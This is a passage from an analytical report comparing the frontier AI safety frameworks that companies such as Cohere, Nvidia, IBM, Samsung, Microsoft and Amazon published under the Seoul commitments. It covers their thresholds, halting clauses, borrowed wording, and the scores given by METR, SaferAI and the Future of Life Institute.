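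In the announcement, Cohere (2025) presented the framework as part of its Seoul commitments and wrote, "We are not focused on speculative risks". Its chief executive had taken a similar line on the day of the commitments. The framework rates four harms by how likely and how severe they are when a business uses the model:

| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | The model summarises CVs for a manager who is hiring | High | High |
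| Insecure code | The model writes code for staff who manage company data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Someone asks a writing assistant for such stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Someone asks for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

Cohere (2025) starts from the customers who buy its models, such as banks and hospitals, which must obey laws on discrimination and data protection. If a model summarises some groups' CVs less favourably, applicants lose jobs and the employer may break the law. If it writes insecure code, attackers may get into the employer's systems. Cohere thinks malicious requests are less likely because employers usually control what staff may do with internal software.

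Cohere also argues that studies of catastrophic risks are immature and often lack a clear account of how the harm would come about. It says research on biological weapons, for example, concentrates on access to information, neglects the other steps an attacker must complete, and does not systematically compare language models with other sources, such as the internet. Cohere therefore bases its decisions on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

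The criticism of the research was partly justified. Five months later, Amazon's evaluation of Nova Premier did not measure uplift either. But weak evidence of a danger does not show that models are safe. A company can measure uplift itself, as Amazon later did for Nova 2.0 Lite. Cohere writes that methods need more work but does not promise to run such studies on its own models. The Seoul commitments were also meant to make companies prepare for severe risks before anyone could observe the harm.

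The argument from business use is sound but limited. An employee who asks the company's assistant how to make a nerve agent risks being caught and dismissed. But many customers start by connecting their own software to Cohere's models over the internet, where an employer's controls may be weaker. Others run the models privately on their own machines. Cohere has no access to those customers' data or systems, so it must rely on them to watch for abuse. Cohere accepts that the same models in a consumer chatbot would have "a different risk profile".

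Cohere's release rule has a more basic flaw. The company considers a model safe to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" compared with the versions it has already launched, a standard it calls its "bright line". Suppose the current model refuses 90% of requests for help with hacking and gives useless help with the rest. A new model also refuses 90%, but its help is good enough to get an amateur into the water plant. The refusal rate shows no regression, although the new model is far more dangerous. The rule also assumes that the earlier model was safe enough. Cohere's chief scientist makes the final decision, under authority delegated by the chief executive.

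Cohere's framework sets no threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable and does not promise to halt development or deployment if mitigations fail. In March 2025, METR found only three of its nine elements in the framework: protection of the weights, accountability and a policy on updates. It later added a fourth, deployment mitigations. Cohere could point out that the Seoul text never defined "severe" and that the framework rates all four harms as potentially high in severity. It could perhaps also have argued that its models were not at the frontier, though it put the word "frontier" in the framework's title. Neither argument would explain why the threshold and the promise to halt are missing.

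Cohere thanks researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute for reviewing its framework. The text repeats two sentences about the final evaluation before launch, almost word for word, on the same page. The announcement on Cohere's website still describes the framework as the first published version, and there is no sign of a second.

### Nvidia: severe risks in a general scoring system

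Nvidia published its framework after the deadline, probably between 10 February and March 2025. METR's index still listed Nvidia among the companies that had published nothing after it added xAI's draft, which dates from 10 February at the earliest. The March edition of METR's comparison included Nvidia's document. A short delay is easy to excuse if the company really joined only on 7 February.

The current text, by Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, applies from August 2025. It describes how Nvidia, best known for its chips, assesses the many AI models it also makes. In a preliminary assessment, staff score each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy:

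| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, or no particular industry | Detecting objects, recommending products, translating | Only responds to requests |
| 2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, farming | Generating text, images or speech | Agent that always acts the same way in the same situation |
| 3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Discovering molecules, altering images | Agent whose actions can vary |
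| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, or many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
| 5 | None listed | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that acts without the user's approval |

The model's overall score is the highest of the three scores rather than their average, so two low scores can't offset a high one. For example, a model that recognises objects in pictures scores 1 on all three if a shop uses it to count stock and it only responds to requests. If a hospital uses it to identify surgical instruments, its use scores 3, so the model scores 3 overall, and engineers must document their safeguards and review them periodically. If the shop's version can act without anyone's approval, it scores 5, and an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, must approve it.

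Nvidia always gives a frontier model an initial risk score of 5 because nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Ordinary safeguards do not lower this score, but Nvidia can reduce it to 4 by testing the model for a narrow use and then technically restricting it to that use.

In the detailed assessment that follows, staff list specific hazards and score each with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

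Frequency runs from 1 to 4. Each of the other factors is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for hazards that last longer, strike faster, or are harder to detect or predict. The result therefore ranges from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

The formula has no term for the number of people a hazard would harm. If a model is very unlikely to help someone release a deadly virus, that risk scores only 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, even with the maximum for every other factor. A coding assistant that often deletes a user's files, instantly and permanently, also scores 16 (4 × 4 × 1) if the deletions are easy to detect and confined to one place. Simkin and colleagues write that the exact figures matter less than comparisons between risks, but the formula gets this comparison wrong. The method is reasonable for finding faults in ordinary products but unsuitable for catastrophes, which are rare and very large.

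The worked example also contains a mistake. In a template for assessing disinformation, the risk score falls from 49 to 5 after Nvidia blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast people can use the model and adds hidden watermarks to its output. But no combination of the permitted values gives 49; the nearest is 48. The figures may have been only placeholders.

Simkin and colleagues recognise that frontier models need additional measures, and name four hazards they may pose, which are cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Nvidia would test a frontier model against extreme but plausible scenarios, let only essential staff access its weights, and use red teams. But few benchmarks exist for these hazards, and the suggested substitutes are tentative. One is to adapt MoleculeNet, a chemistry benchmark, to test whether a model can generate toxic compounds.

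Nvidia's framework therefore covers severe risks but does not focus on them. It sets no level of ability at which a risk becomes intolerable, and in effect leaves that judgment to the company's committee. Nvidia says it has no frontier models in development, which it defines as models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. It also argues that it makes too many kinds of model to prescribe the same safeguards for all of them. Both are fair reasons for a general system, but even without a frontier model, Nvidia could have stated what it would refuse to build.

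The August text refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but gives no conditions for using them. In December 2025, METR credited Nvidia with conditions for halting development and with accountability, neither of which it had credited in March. Nvidia may have strengthened the document in August, or METR may have read it more generously the second time, as it seems to have done with Cohere.

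## Signatories that published something else or nothing

Nvidia was the twelfth signatory to publish a safety framework, and METR still counted twelve in the latest edition of its comparison, from December 2025. In its index of policies, METR listed six other signatories as having published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It listed IBM and Samsung separately because they had published documents of another kind.

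### The count on 10 February 2025

Fewer companies had a framework on the day of the deadline:

| Position on 10 February 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Finished framework | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024), Naver (June 2024), Magic (July 2024), Meta (3 February), G42 (6 February), Microsoft (8 February) |
| Finished framework, perhaps a day late | Amazon (between 8 and 11 February), Cohere (announced on 11 February, possibly online earlier) |
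| Draft | xAI (10 February) |
| Another kind of document | IBM (7 February), Samsung (February, exact day unclear) |
| Nothing yet | Nvidia (published by March) |
| Nothing, and still nothing in December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

At least eight signatories therefore had a finished framework by the deadline, or ten if Amazon and Cohere also met it. Seven to nine of them were among the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul, because Magic joined later.

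Hardly any signatories published after the summit. In an earlier version of its index, which already included xAI's draft, METR listed seven companies as having published nothing. By December 2025, only Nvidia had left that list.

The Midas Project judged the documents' contents as well as their existence, so its results were worse. Its press release, which Journal of Cyber Policy carried on 19 February 2025, said that ten of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, divides the ten into four that partly complied and six that fell short. By METR's count, six of the original signatories also had no framework, if IBM and Samsung are included. Those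 six probably received the F grades, though the press release does not list the companies that failed.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, but only ten of them were among the sixteen original signatories, since Magic and Nvidia were not. Only five of the twelve had published by December 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic. Some websites wrongly claim that twelve of the sixteen had published by then. They may have misread the December 2025 comparison, in which METR mentions the sixteen companies of May 2024 shortly before giving the current total of twelve. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) gives the right total but states that the twelve companies published their frameworks "in 2025", when five of them had first done so earlier.

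The total of twelve may be out of date in late 2026. Naver revised its framework in July 2026 and would probably no longer qualify in a strict count of frameworks for severe risks. Any of the six companies without a framework may also have published one since METR's last count.

### IBM: a summary of existing governance

On 7 February 2025, IBM announced that it was publishing more details of how its AI governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". Meta made the stronger claim that its framework fulfilled the commitments.

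IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) is a short article on the company's website. It refers to IBM's ethics principles, its data management and a guide to the responsible use of its Granite language models, which had come out the previous October. The guide covers preparing data, training the model, testing it and screening it for vulnerabilities, and improving it after feedback. Most of the rest of the article lists ten "recent highlights", including a partnership IBM co-founded in 2016 and software tools it has donated since 2018.

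IBM's main argument for openness is that if anyone can inspect a model, more people will look for its weaknesses, and developers will be more likely to find and repair them. This is reasonable for ordinary faults but works less well for a dangerous ability, because IBM cannot make people who have already downloaded the weights install a safer version. Meta also defended open release but, unlike IBM, set conditions under which it would withhold a model.

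IBM does not argue in the article that its Granite models, which it sells to businesses, are too weak to count as frontier models.

### Samsung: safety on the device

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers on-device AI, which runs on a phone or household appliance instead of in a data centre. Unlike IBM's article, it sets out a procedure for testing a model:

1. The evaluators and the model's developers decide which threats to consider and what resources the tests need.
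2. They assess the model's risks, then choose benchmarks and design attacks on it.
3. They run the tests in an isolated environment, compare the model with others, and report interim results to the developers.
4. If they find a weakness, the developers retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the evaluators test again.

Samsung's approach is a sensible way to find faults, and it applies to every model. But it measures toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability, and a model could do well on all of these and still help amateurs break into a water plant. The red team, which looks for security threats, might discover the problem, but Samsung does not specify any result that would prevent a release.

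Samsung may have written the document to meet a different promise. In *AI Ethics*, a page on its website, the company writes that it joined the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" in May 2024 and fulfilled it at the Paris summit, partly by announcing its safety framework. The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* also describes the business pledge, a separate agreement among fourteen companies whose themes included innovation and inclusion. It was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung also signed, that called for a safety framework by the French summit. Samsung may have confused the two promises on its website, or it may have set out to meet only the broader business pledge.

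A comparison with the eight Seoul paragraphs shows the same gap in both documents:

| Seoul paragraph | IBM | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Partly, through testing of Granite models | Largely, but without any severe risk |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No | No |
| III. Explain mitigations and security for weights | Partly, through tools that detect risky prompts and answers | Partly, through retraining or replacing a model |
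| IV. Set a process for a model that reaches a threshold, and promise to stop | No | No |
| V. Keep improving and contribute to standards | Yes, at length | Barely |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Partly, in general terms | Partly, by naming the AI Strategy Team |
| VII. Tell the public about I to VI | Only as far as the answers above go | Only as far as the answers above go |
| VIII. Explain the part outsiders play | Partly, through open-source scrutiny | No |

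Samsung has a fair reason for leaving out catastrophes, since a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to be among the most capable in the world. But it could have said, as Nvidia did, that it builds no frontier models.

METR distinguishes the IBM and Samsung documents from the twelve frameworks less firmly than its index suggests. In a footnote to its comparison, METR says IBM and Samsung published "similar documents" in response to the commitments. It also counts Cohere's framework among the twelve, although that framework too lacks thresholds and a halting clause. Cohere's framework does at least rate specific harms and set a rule for launching a model, but Samsung's document is hardly weaker on testing.

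### The six with nothing

The UK government evidently expected a framework from every signatory, since it announced on the day they signed that companies without one "will each publish" one. The six could say in their defence that none of them had a frontier model, but a company without such a model can still write a framework, as Magic did, and METR offers a sample framework for "pre-frontier" AI.

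The preamble to the commitments, preserved in AGORA, also allowed a company to change its approach if it told the public and gave its reasons. A company that had decided a safety framework made no sense for its business could therefore have published a page explaining why.

Inflection had the clearest change of business. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff, and Inflection moved from its consumer chatbot to selling AI to companies. It may have had neither the people nor the models for a framework after that, but it already knew about these changes when it signed the commitments two months later.

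Three of the six, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, are Chinese. According to MLex, MiniMax makes chatbots that play characters and models that handle several kinds of media, while 01.AI specialises in open-source language models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, suggested in January that more Chinese signatures could help lay the groundwork for a worldwide consensus among AI companies. But ten months after MiniMax and 01.AI joined, none of the three had a framework on METR's list.

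The domestic commitments that Chinese companies signed in December 2024 include red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal security structures. They include no red lines, so a company could keep all of them without setting a threshold for intolerable risk, which the Seoul commitments call for.

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, did not publish a framework. Its location does not explain this, because G42, also in Abu Dhabi, produced one of the more complete frameworks.

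Mistral is the only European company among the twenty. In July 2026, Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute had given Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failing grades in its safety index. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, while xAI had published a framework.

Mistral may have written a framework without publishing it. Mistral and IBM both signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models must write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. They have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, according to the passages that METR quotes. A company could therefore comply with the code and still break its Seoul promise to publish. California's law, by contrast, requires large frontier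 developers to post their frameworks prominently on their websites.

### What governments did about it

The Paris summit did not hold the companies to account. Its declaration praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not mention the missing frameworks. It also contained no shared risk thresholds, although 27 countries and the European Union had agreed to develop them, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In *AI Policy Corner*, Wilhelm (2025) observed that speakers in Paris emphasised the benefits of AI more than its dangers. He thought this left the future of the Seoul commitments uncertain, although they still applied to all twenty signatories.

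The British government planned to go beyond the voluntary commitments. In a written answer on 15 January 2025 (UK Parliament, 2025), it repeated that it intended to build on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul by imposing binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". A law aimed at so few companies might well not have covered most of the six, and the government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no such bill.

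In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked what the government was doing to make sure all the signatories honoured their commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, replied, "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements." She added that the AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She did not mention in her answer that the deadline had passed five months earlier or name a company that had missed it.

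Clark gave nearly the same reply that day when asked whether Google had complied in the case of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. She welcomed Google's latest framework and its plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. But according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), she did not say whether the government thought Google had complied.

By September 2026, the House of Commons science committee had written to the government about an AI incident. It asked whether voluntary commitments from the companies "remain sufficient" or whether ministers were considering further legal requirements.

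## What the new frameworks took from earlier ones

Companies publishing their first framework for Paris could draw on those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published before the Seoul summit. METR, which had proposed such frameworks in 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also published guidance on what a framework should contain. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft belong to the Forum along with the three earlier companies, so staff at all six could also exchange ideas in private.

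### What the drafters could read

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rates a model low, medium, high or critical in four fields: cyber attacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. It gives a reason for every level. It rates the model first without safeguards and then with them. It may deploy the model only if the score with safeguards is medium or below, and may develop it further only if that score is high or below. OpenAI (2025) restated both rules in an update for the Paris summit, so the scheme was still in force when the new frameworks came out.

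Four days before the Seoul summit, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced a different design in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has seven "Critical Capability Levels", each a dangerous ability in biology, cyber attacks, AI research or autonomy. The company aims to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning and after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. It sets the tests so that a model should trigger them at least one such interval before reaching a critical level. It then chooses protections from two scales, one against theft and one against misuse.

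The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) pairs each capability threshold with the safeguards it requires. For example, if a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon, Anthropic must protect it against persistent misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it acts as though the model had crossed it.

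In August 2024, METR published a list of the elements these three documents shared, with excerpts from each, so a drafter could compare versions of a clause. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a sample policy with blanks for the thresholds and placeholders for the responsible committee and the outside auditor. METR notes in *Published company policies* that its samples are illustrative, not recommendations.

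The Forum had issued two briefs, one on the components of a safety framework and one on types of safety test. METR was listing the first as a resource soon after the Paris summit. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework on 4 February, a day after Meta published its own and four days before Microsoft did, which was too late for either company to make much use of the revision.

| Date | Document |
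|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | First version of Anthropic's policy |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's framework |
| 17 May 2024 | First version of Google DeepMind's framework |
| August 2024, updated in November | METR's list of common elements |
| 15 October 2024 | Second version of Anthropic's policy |
| Undated, but cites a paper from December 2024 | METR's sample policy |
| 4 February 2025 | Second version of Google DeepMind's framework |

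Naver and Magic, which published in the summer of 2024, could use only METR's 2023 proposal and the first versions of the three frameworks. The companies that published in February 2025 could also use METR's list and Anthropic's second version.

### Acknowledgements and citations

Amazon thanks METR for feedback, and G42 thanks METR and SaferAI. These acknowledgements don't show how much the feedback changed either framework, since METR may have suggested whole thresholds or only corrected a few sentences. Amazon's framework lacks a promise to halt development, which is one of METR's common elements, so if METR suggested adding one, Amazon did not take the advice.

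Amazon cites the Forum's brief on safety tests twice, once for its definition of uplift and once for its "safeguards evaluation". Amazon's procedure measures danger and protection separately, which is one of its better features and seems to have been taken from the Forum.

Microsoft's framework shares distinctive phrases with documents by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR, although it does not name any of them.

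### Shared structure

A similar structure is weak evidence of borrowing, because the Seoul commitments required thresholds, mitigations and a promise to stop. Features that the commitments did not require are better evidence. One is a commitment to elicitation, which METR found in all three earlier frameworks and in those of Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon.

Naver announced its framework exactly a month after Google DeepMind, and promised to test frontier models every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. Both figures are Google DeepMind's. Anthropic later chose six months and a fourfold increase, so they were not an industry standard. In Google DeepMind's framework, the interval determines how early the tests must give warning. Naver kept the interval but specified no test, so the figures no longer served that purpose.

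Microsoft's scheme closely matches OpenAI's. Both companies use the same four ratings, score a model before and after mitigation, and allow deployment only at medium or below. Microsoft calls the abilities it looks for "tracked" capabilities, and OpenAI has "Tracked Risk Categories". Microsoft probably didn't arrive at all of these features independently, though it could have done so for the four-level scale alone.

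OpenAI's and Microsoft's pre-mitigation scores measure different things. OpenAI tests versions of the model trained for the particular misuse, "without any mitigations in place". Microsoft kept the label but lets its assessors consider possible safeguards before scoring, a flaw that does not come from OpenAI.

Its two-stage testing has a different precedent. Anthropic begins with a preliminary assessment and tests a model comprehensively only if it is notably more capable than the last one it tested. METR's sample also starts with general benchmarks that are easy to run, and requires tests for dangerous abilities once a model scores too high on them.

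The resemblance between Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" and Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" is not enough to show that Amazon borrowed from Google DeepMind, and Amazon has fewer thresholds. Google DeepMind has one biological level for models that help amateurs and another for models that help experts, while Amazon has only the first. For AI research, Google DeepMind has a level for a model that could, for example, triple the pace of progress in algorithms, and a higher one for full automation, but Amazon has a threshold only for full automation. If Amazon did start from Google DeepMind's list, it left out the lower AI research level, which would have given it an earlier warning.

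### Shared wording

Long, unusual phrases are the best evidence that one text draws on another. "Uplift" and "red-teaming" don't count, because everyone in the field uses them. The passages below are harder to explain by chance:

| Microsoft, February 2025 | Similar passage |
|---|---|
| "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs" | The same words, in Google DeepMind's framework |
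| "hardened tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging" | The same words with an added comma, in Google DeepMind's framework |
| "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains or developing complex malware" | "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains, developing complex malware", in Anthropic's policy |
| "novel and effective strategies against hardened targets" | "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", in OpenAI's framework |
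| "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance" | "whatever tools and plugins will maximize its odds of success", in METR's sample |
| "made public at the same time as we adopt them" | "made public at the same time that we adopt them", in METR's sample |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published their frameworks months before Microsoft did, so Microsoft must have used them, or something derived from them. Anthropic had listed zero-day exploit chains (attacks that combine several unknown software flaws) as an ability to investigate, without a firm threshold. Microsoft adapted this by making them an example of a high risk, a level at which it won't release a model unless it can reduce the risk.

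It is less certain whether Microsoft's framework borrowed from METR's sample or the reverse. METR may have finished the sample after Microsoft's framework came out, or both may draw on an older text. The sample's comparison scores stop at OpenAI's o1 and the latest paper it cites is from December 2024, so METR probably wrote it around the turn of the year. That would have left Microsoft time to use it, but there is no proof that Microsoft saw it.

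If Microsoft drew on METR's sample policy, it kept much of the procedure but weakened the checks on it. The sample requires a committee to approve changes to the policy at least two weeks before the company adopts them, and requires the company to publish them on adoption. At Microsoft, the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes beforehand, with no minimum period, and Microsoft publishes them "where appropriate". The sample also calls for a yearly audit by an outside organisation, while Microsoft relies on internal audit.

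Microsoft's framework uses the term "safety buffer" in a heading but seems to have dropped its meaning. Google DeepMind uses the term for the gap between the point where its tests trigger a warning and the critical level. The paragraph under Microsoft's heading describes no such gap, unless Microsoft means that it keeps some distance from the critical level by stopping deployment at the high level.

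### The biological threshold

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reviewed its six members' frameworks in its *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological risks, published three months after the Paris summit. It found "slight variations on the same core" threshold: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. Four companies' passages on amateurs show how similar the frameworks are, and all four also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

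| | How much help | To whom | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023, high | "meaningfully improved assistance" | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field | Create a threat | Not stated at this level |
| Anthropic, 2024 | "significantly help" | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Online resources as of 2023 |
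| Microsoft, 2025, high | "meaningful uplift" | A "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a scientific education | Develop and deliver a known threat | Tools and information available now |
| Amazon, 2025 | "material uplift" | A "non-subject matter expert" | "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon | Public research and existing tools |

The wording is most similar in the first column, where the four companies use near-synonyms and none gives a figure. The Forum noted that "significant" still needs a definition. Microsoft's passage combines features of several earlier frameworks. It distinguishes known from novel threats, as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks do. Microsoft and Google DeepMind both define an expert by a doctorate, and Anthropic gives a science degree as its example of basic training.

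The baseline in the last column can change the result. Suppose that fifty amateurs attempt a laboratory task. Two would succeed with the online resources of 2023, ten with the tools available at the time of the test, and thirteen with a new model. Anthropic's wording, as METR quoted it in March 2025, compares the model with the 2023 resources, so the model adds eleven successes. Amazon and Microsoft compare it with the tools available at the time of the test, so it adds three. One company might therefore have to add safeguards while another saw little reason to act, even though their thresholds sound similar.

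The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that a fixed baseline stops danger from building up unnoticed as everyone's tools improve, but may become too inflexible over time. It adds that a company with a fixed standard could be at a disadvantage if its rivals were less careful.

OpenAI's text also helps explain a gap in Microsoft's thresholds for experts. At OpenAI's medium level, a model gives experts "meaningfully improved assistance" with a known weapon. OpenAI calls this risk limited because experts already have the expertise, and a reputation. Microsoft reduced the help at its medium level to "some assistance" and included no column of reasons. As a result, its definitions do not properly cover a model that greatly speeds up an expert's work on a known weapon, which clearly belongs at medium in OpenAI's scheme. Microsoft would have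 done better to copy OpenAI more closely, since the Seoul commitments asked companies to explain their thresholds.

### Where the companies went their own way

Meta's "outcomes-led" method departs from the pattern, though less than the name suggests. Like Meta, Google DeepMind began with the main paths to serious harm and worked back to the abilities a model would need. But it used those abilities as its thresholds, whereas Meta's thresholds depend on whether the model would uniquely enable a particular threat scenario.

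Meta may also have influenced the Forum. Meta's four criteria for including a risk (plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable) closely match four features in the Forum's June 2025 report: credibility, severity, heightened marginal risk, and velocity or irreversibility. That report appeared four months after Meta's framework. Since Meta is a member of the Forum, its staff may have brought the criteria there or learned them in earlier discussions.

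xAI's reliance on benchmark limits has no close parallel in the three earlier frameworks. METR's sample does use limits of this kind, although only to decide when fuller testing should begin. It names three of the benchmarks in xAI's draft and gives the same expert scores for two of them, ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench. This isn't good evidence of copying, because anyone who chose those tests could have taken the scores from their published descriptions.

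Cohere's framework differs most in substance from the earlier ones because it rejects their shared focus on catastrophe. That choice follows from Cohere's business and its criticism of the research, not from any template.

Amazon's framework also omits something that all three earlier companies had, a way of acting before they were certain that a model was dangerous. Anthropic assumed a model was dangerous if its tests were inconclusive, OpenAI responded to forecasts of high risk, and Google DeepMind set its tests to give early warning. Amazon has to add safeguards only when tests "demonstrate" that a model has reached a threshold. If the water plant trial gave an unclear result, Anthropic would have to strengthen its safeguards, while Amazon could continue as before.

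### Haste or deliberate convergence

The careless borrowing fits the idea that companies copied to avoid thinking for themselves. A company short of time could take a recognised scale or a ready-made sentence without working out what it was for. Naver's interval without a test and Microsoft's "safety buffer" both look like examples. But Naver published eight months before the deadline, so careless borrowing can happen without time pressure. Microsoft also combined and reworded passages from several documents, which takes more work than filling in a single template.

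The likeness may instead be deliberate. In 2023, OpenAI encouraged other companies "to adopt similar approaches". Anthropic hoped that its policy would serve as a prototype for other companies, set an industry standard and inform regulation. Amazon describes bodies such as the Forum as a chance to "adopt recommendations from other leading companies". *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentary on the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, also favoured standardisation, but noted that the companies differed in philosophy, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind rating individual abilities and Anthropic using broader safety levels.

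Common terms would help outsiders compare companies and help lawmakers write rules that apply to all of them. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly builds the frameworks into its reporting requirements. Templates for the frameworks have also begun to draw on the law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025) draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice and secondarily on METR's own list of common elements.

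Deliberate borrowing is the better-supported explanation for Microsoft and Amazon, because both had access to the same industry discussions and both changed what they took. Haste may also have contributed, since a company with little time has an extra reason to use a form that others already accept. But the frameworks have converged mostly in wording. An auditor could use the shared terms to find corresponding passages, but could not expect two companies to give the same model the same rating.

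Even a faithful copy of an earlier framework would have had limits. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a framework could not score well simply by resembling earlier AI frameworks. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%.

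## How long and how specific the frameworks were, and whether the deadline explains it

The frameworks shared a lot of wording but differed in length, and even more in how firmly they bound the companies. If lack of time caused their weaknesses, companies that published well before the Paris deadline should have written better frameworks, and companies that published at the last minute should have fixed theirs after the summit.

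### Length

The table counts the words of the main text in three of the February 2025 versions, without footnotes and appendices:

| Company | Words of main text | What the appendices add |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 5,700 | Definitions |
| Microsoft | About 3,100 | Thresholds and a change log |
| Amazon | About 2,600 | Existing security measures |

The figure for Meta is an estimate, and the one for Microsoft leaves out the final page of the main text. This way of counting puts Microsoft at a disadvantage because its thresholds, the most specific part of its framework, are in an appendix. Amazon's appendix nearly doubles the length of its document without adding a threshold or a test, so length is a poor guide to how specific a framework is.

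The other frameworks were not long either. xAI's draft is eight pages, as is Amazon's framework with its appendix. Stelling and colleagues read "over 100 pages" to score all twelve companies' frameworks, some in later versions, an average of at least eight pages each.

Amazon could have finished its main text by the Paris deadline by writing ten words a day from the Seoul summit. But word counts don't measure the slow part of the work, which is choosing thresholds, designing tests and getting managers and lawyers to agree.

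### Presence and quality

In March 2025, METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- mitigations for deployed models
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- full elicitation of a model's abilities in tests
- a schedule for tests
- accountability
- a policy on updating the framework

Only the last of these appeared in all twelve. Conditions for halting development and a commitment on elicitation were the rarest; seven companies included each.

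METR recorded whether an element was present, whereas two other groups graded the frameworks. One was the research group SaferAI, for which Stelling and colleagues scored each company on 65 criteria. A company gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The wording "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The final score gives equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

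The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses the same four headings for its grade on safety frameworks. Seven outside experts gave nine companies letter grades, each weighing the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. Only five of the nine companies are among METR's twelve.

| Company | METR elements, March 2025 | SaferAI score, 2026 edition | Future of Life Institute framework grade, July 2026 |
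|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 8 | 21% | C- |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | Not graded |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | Not graded |
| xAI | 5 | 16% | D |
| Cohere | 3 | 8% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 3 | 16% | Not graded |

A high count in the first column does not mean that a framework is good. METR credits xAI with capability thresholds, although the limits in xAI's draft were examples beside the placeholder "X%". Microsoft's framework has all nine elements and Meta's has eight, but SaferAI scores Meta's higher because Meta describes its threat scenarios in more detail. METR's count also doesn't change when a company weakens a commitment but keeps it. Eight of the twelve companies had the same totals in METR's December 2025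 edition as in March, including Google DeepMind, which had made several of its commitments vaguer between the two editions.

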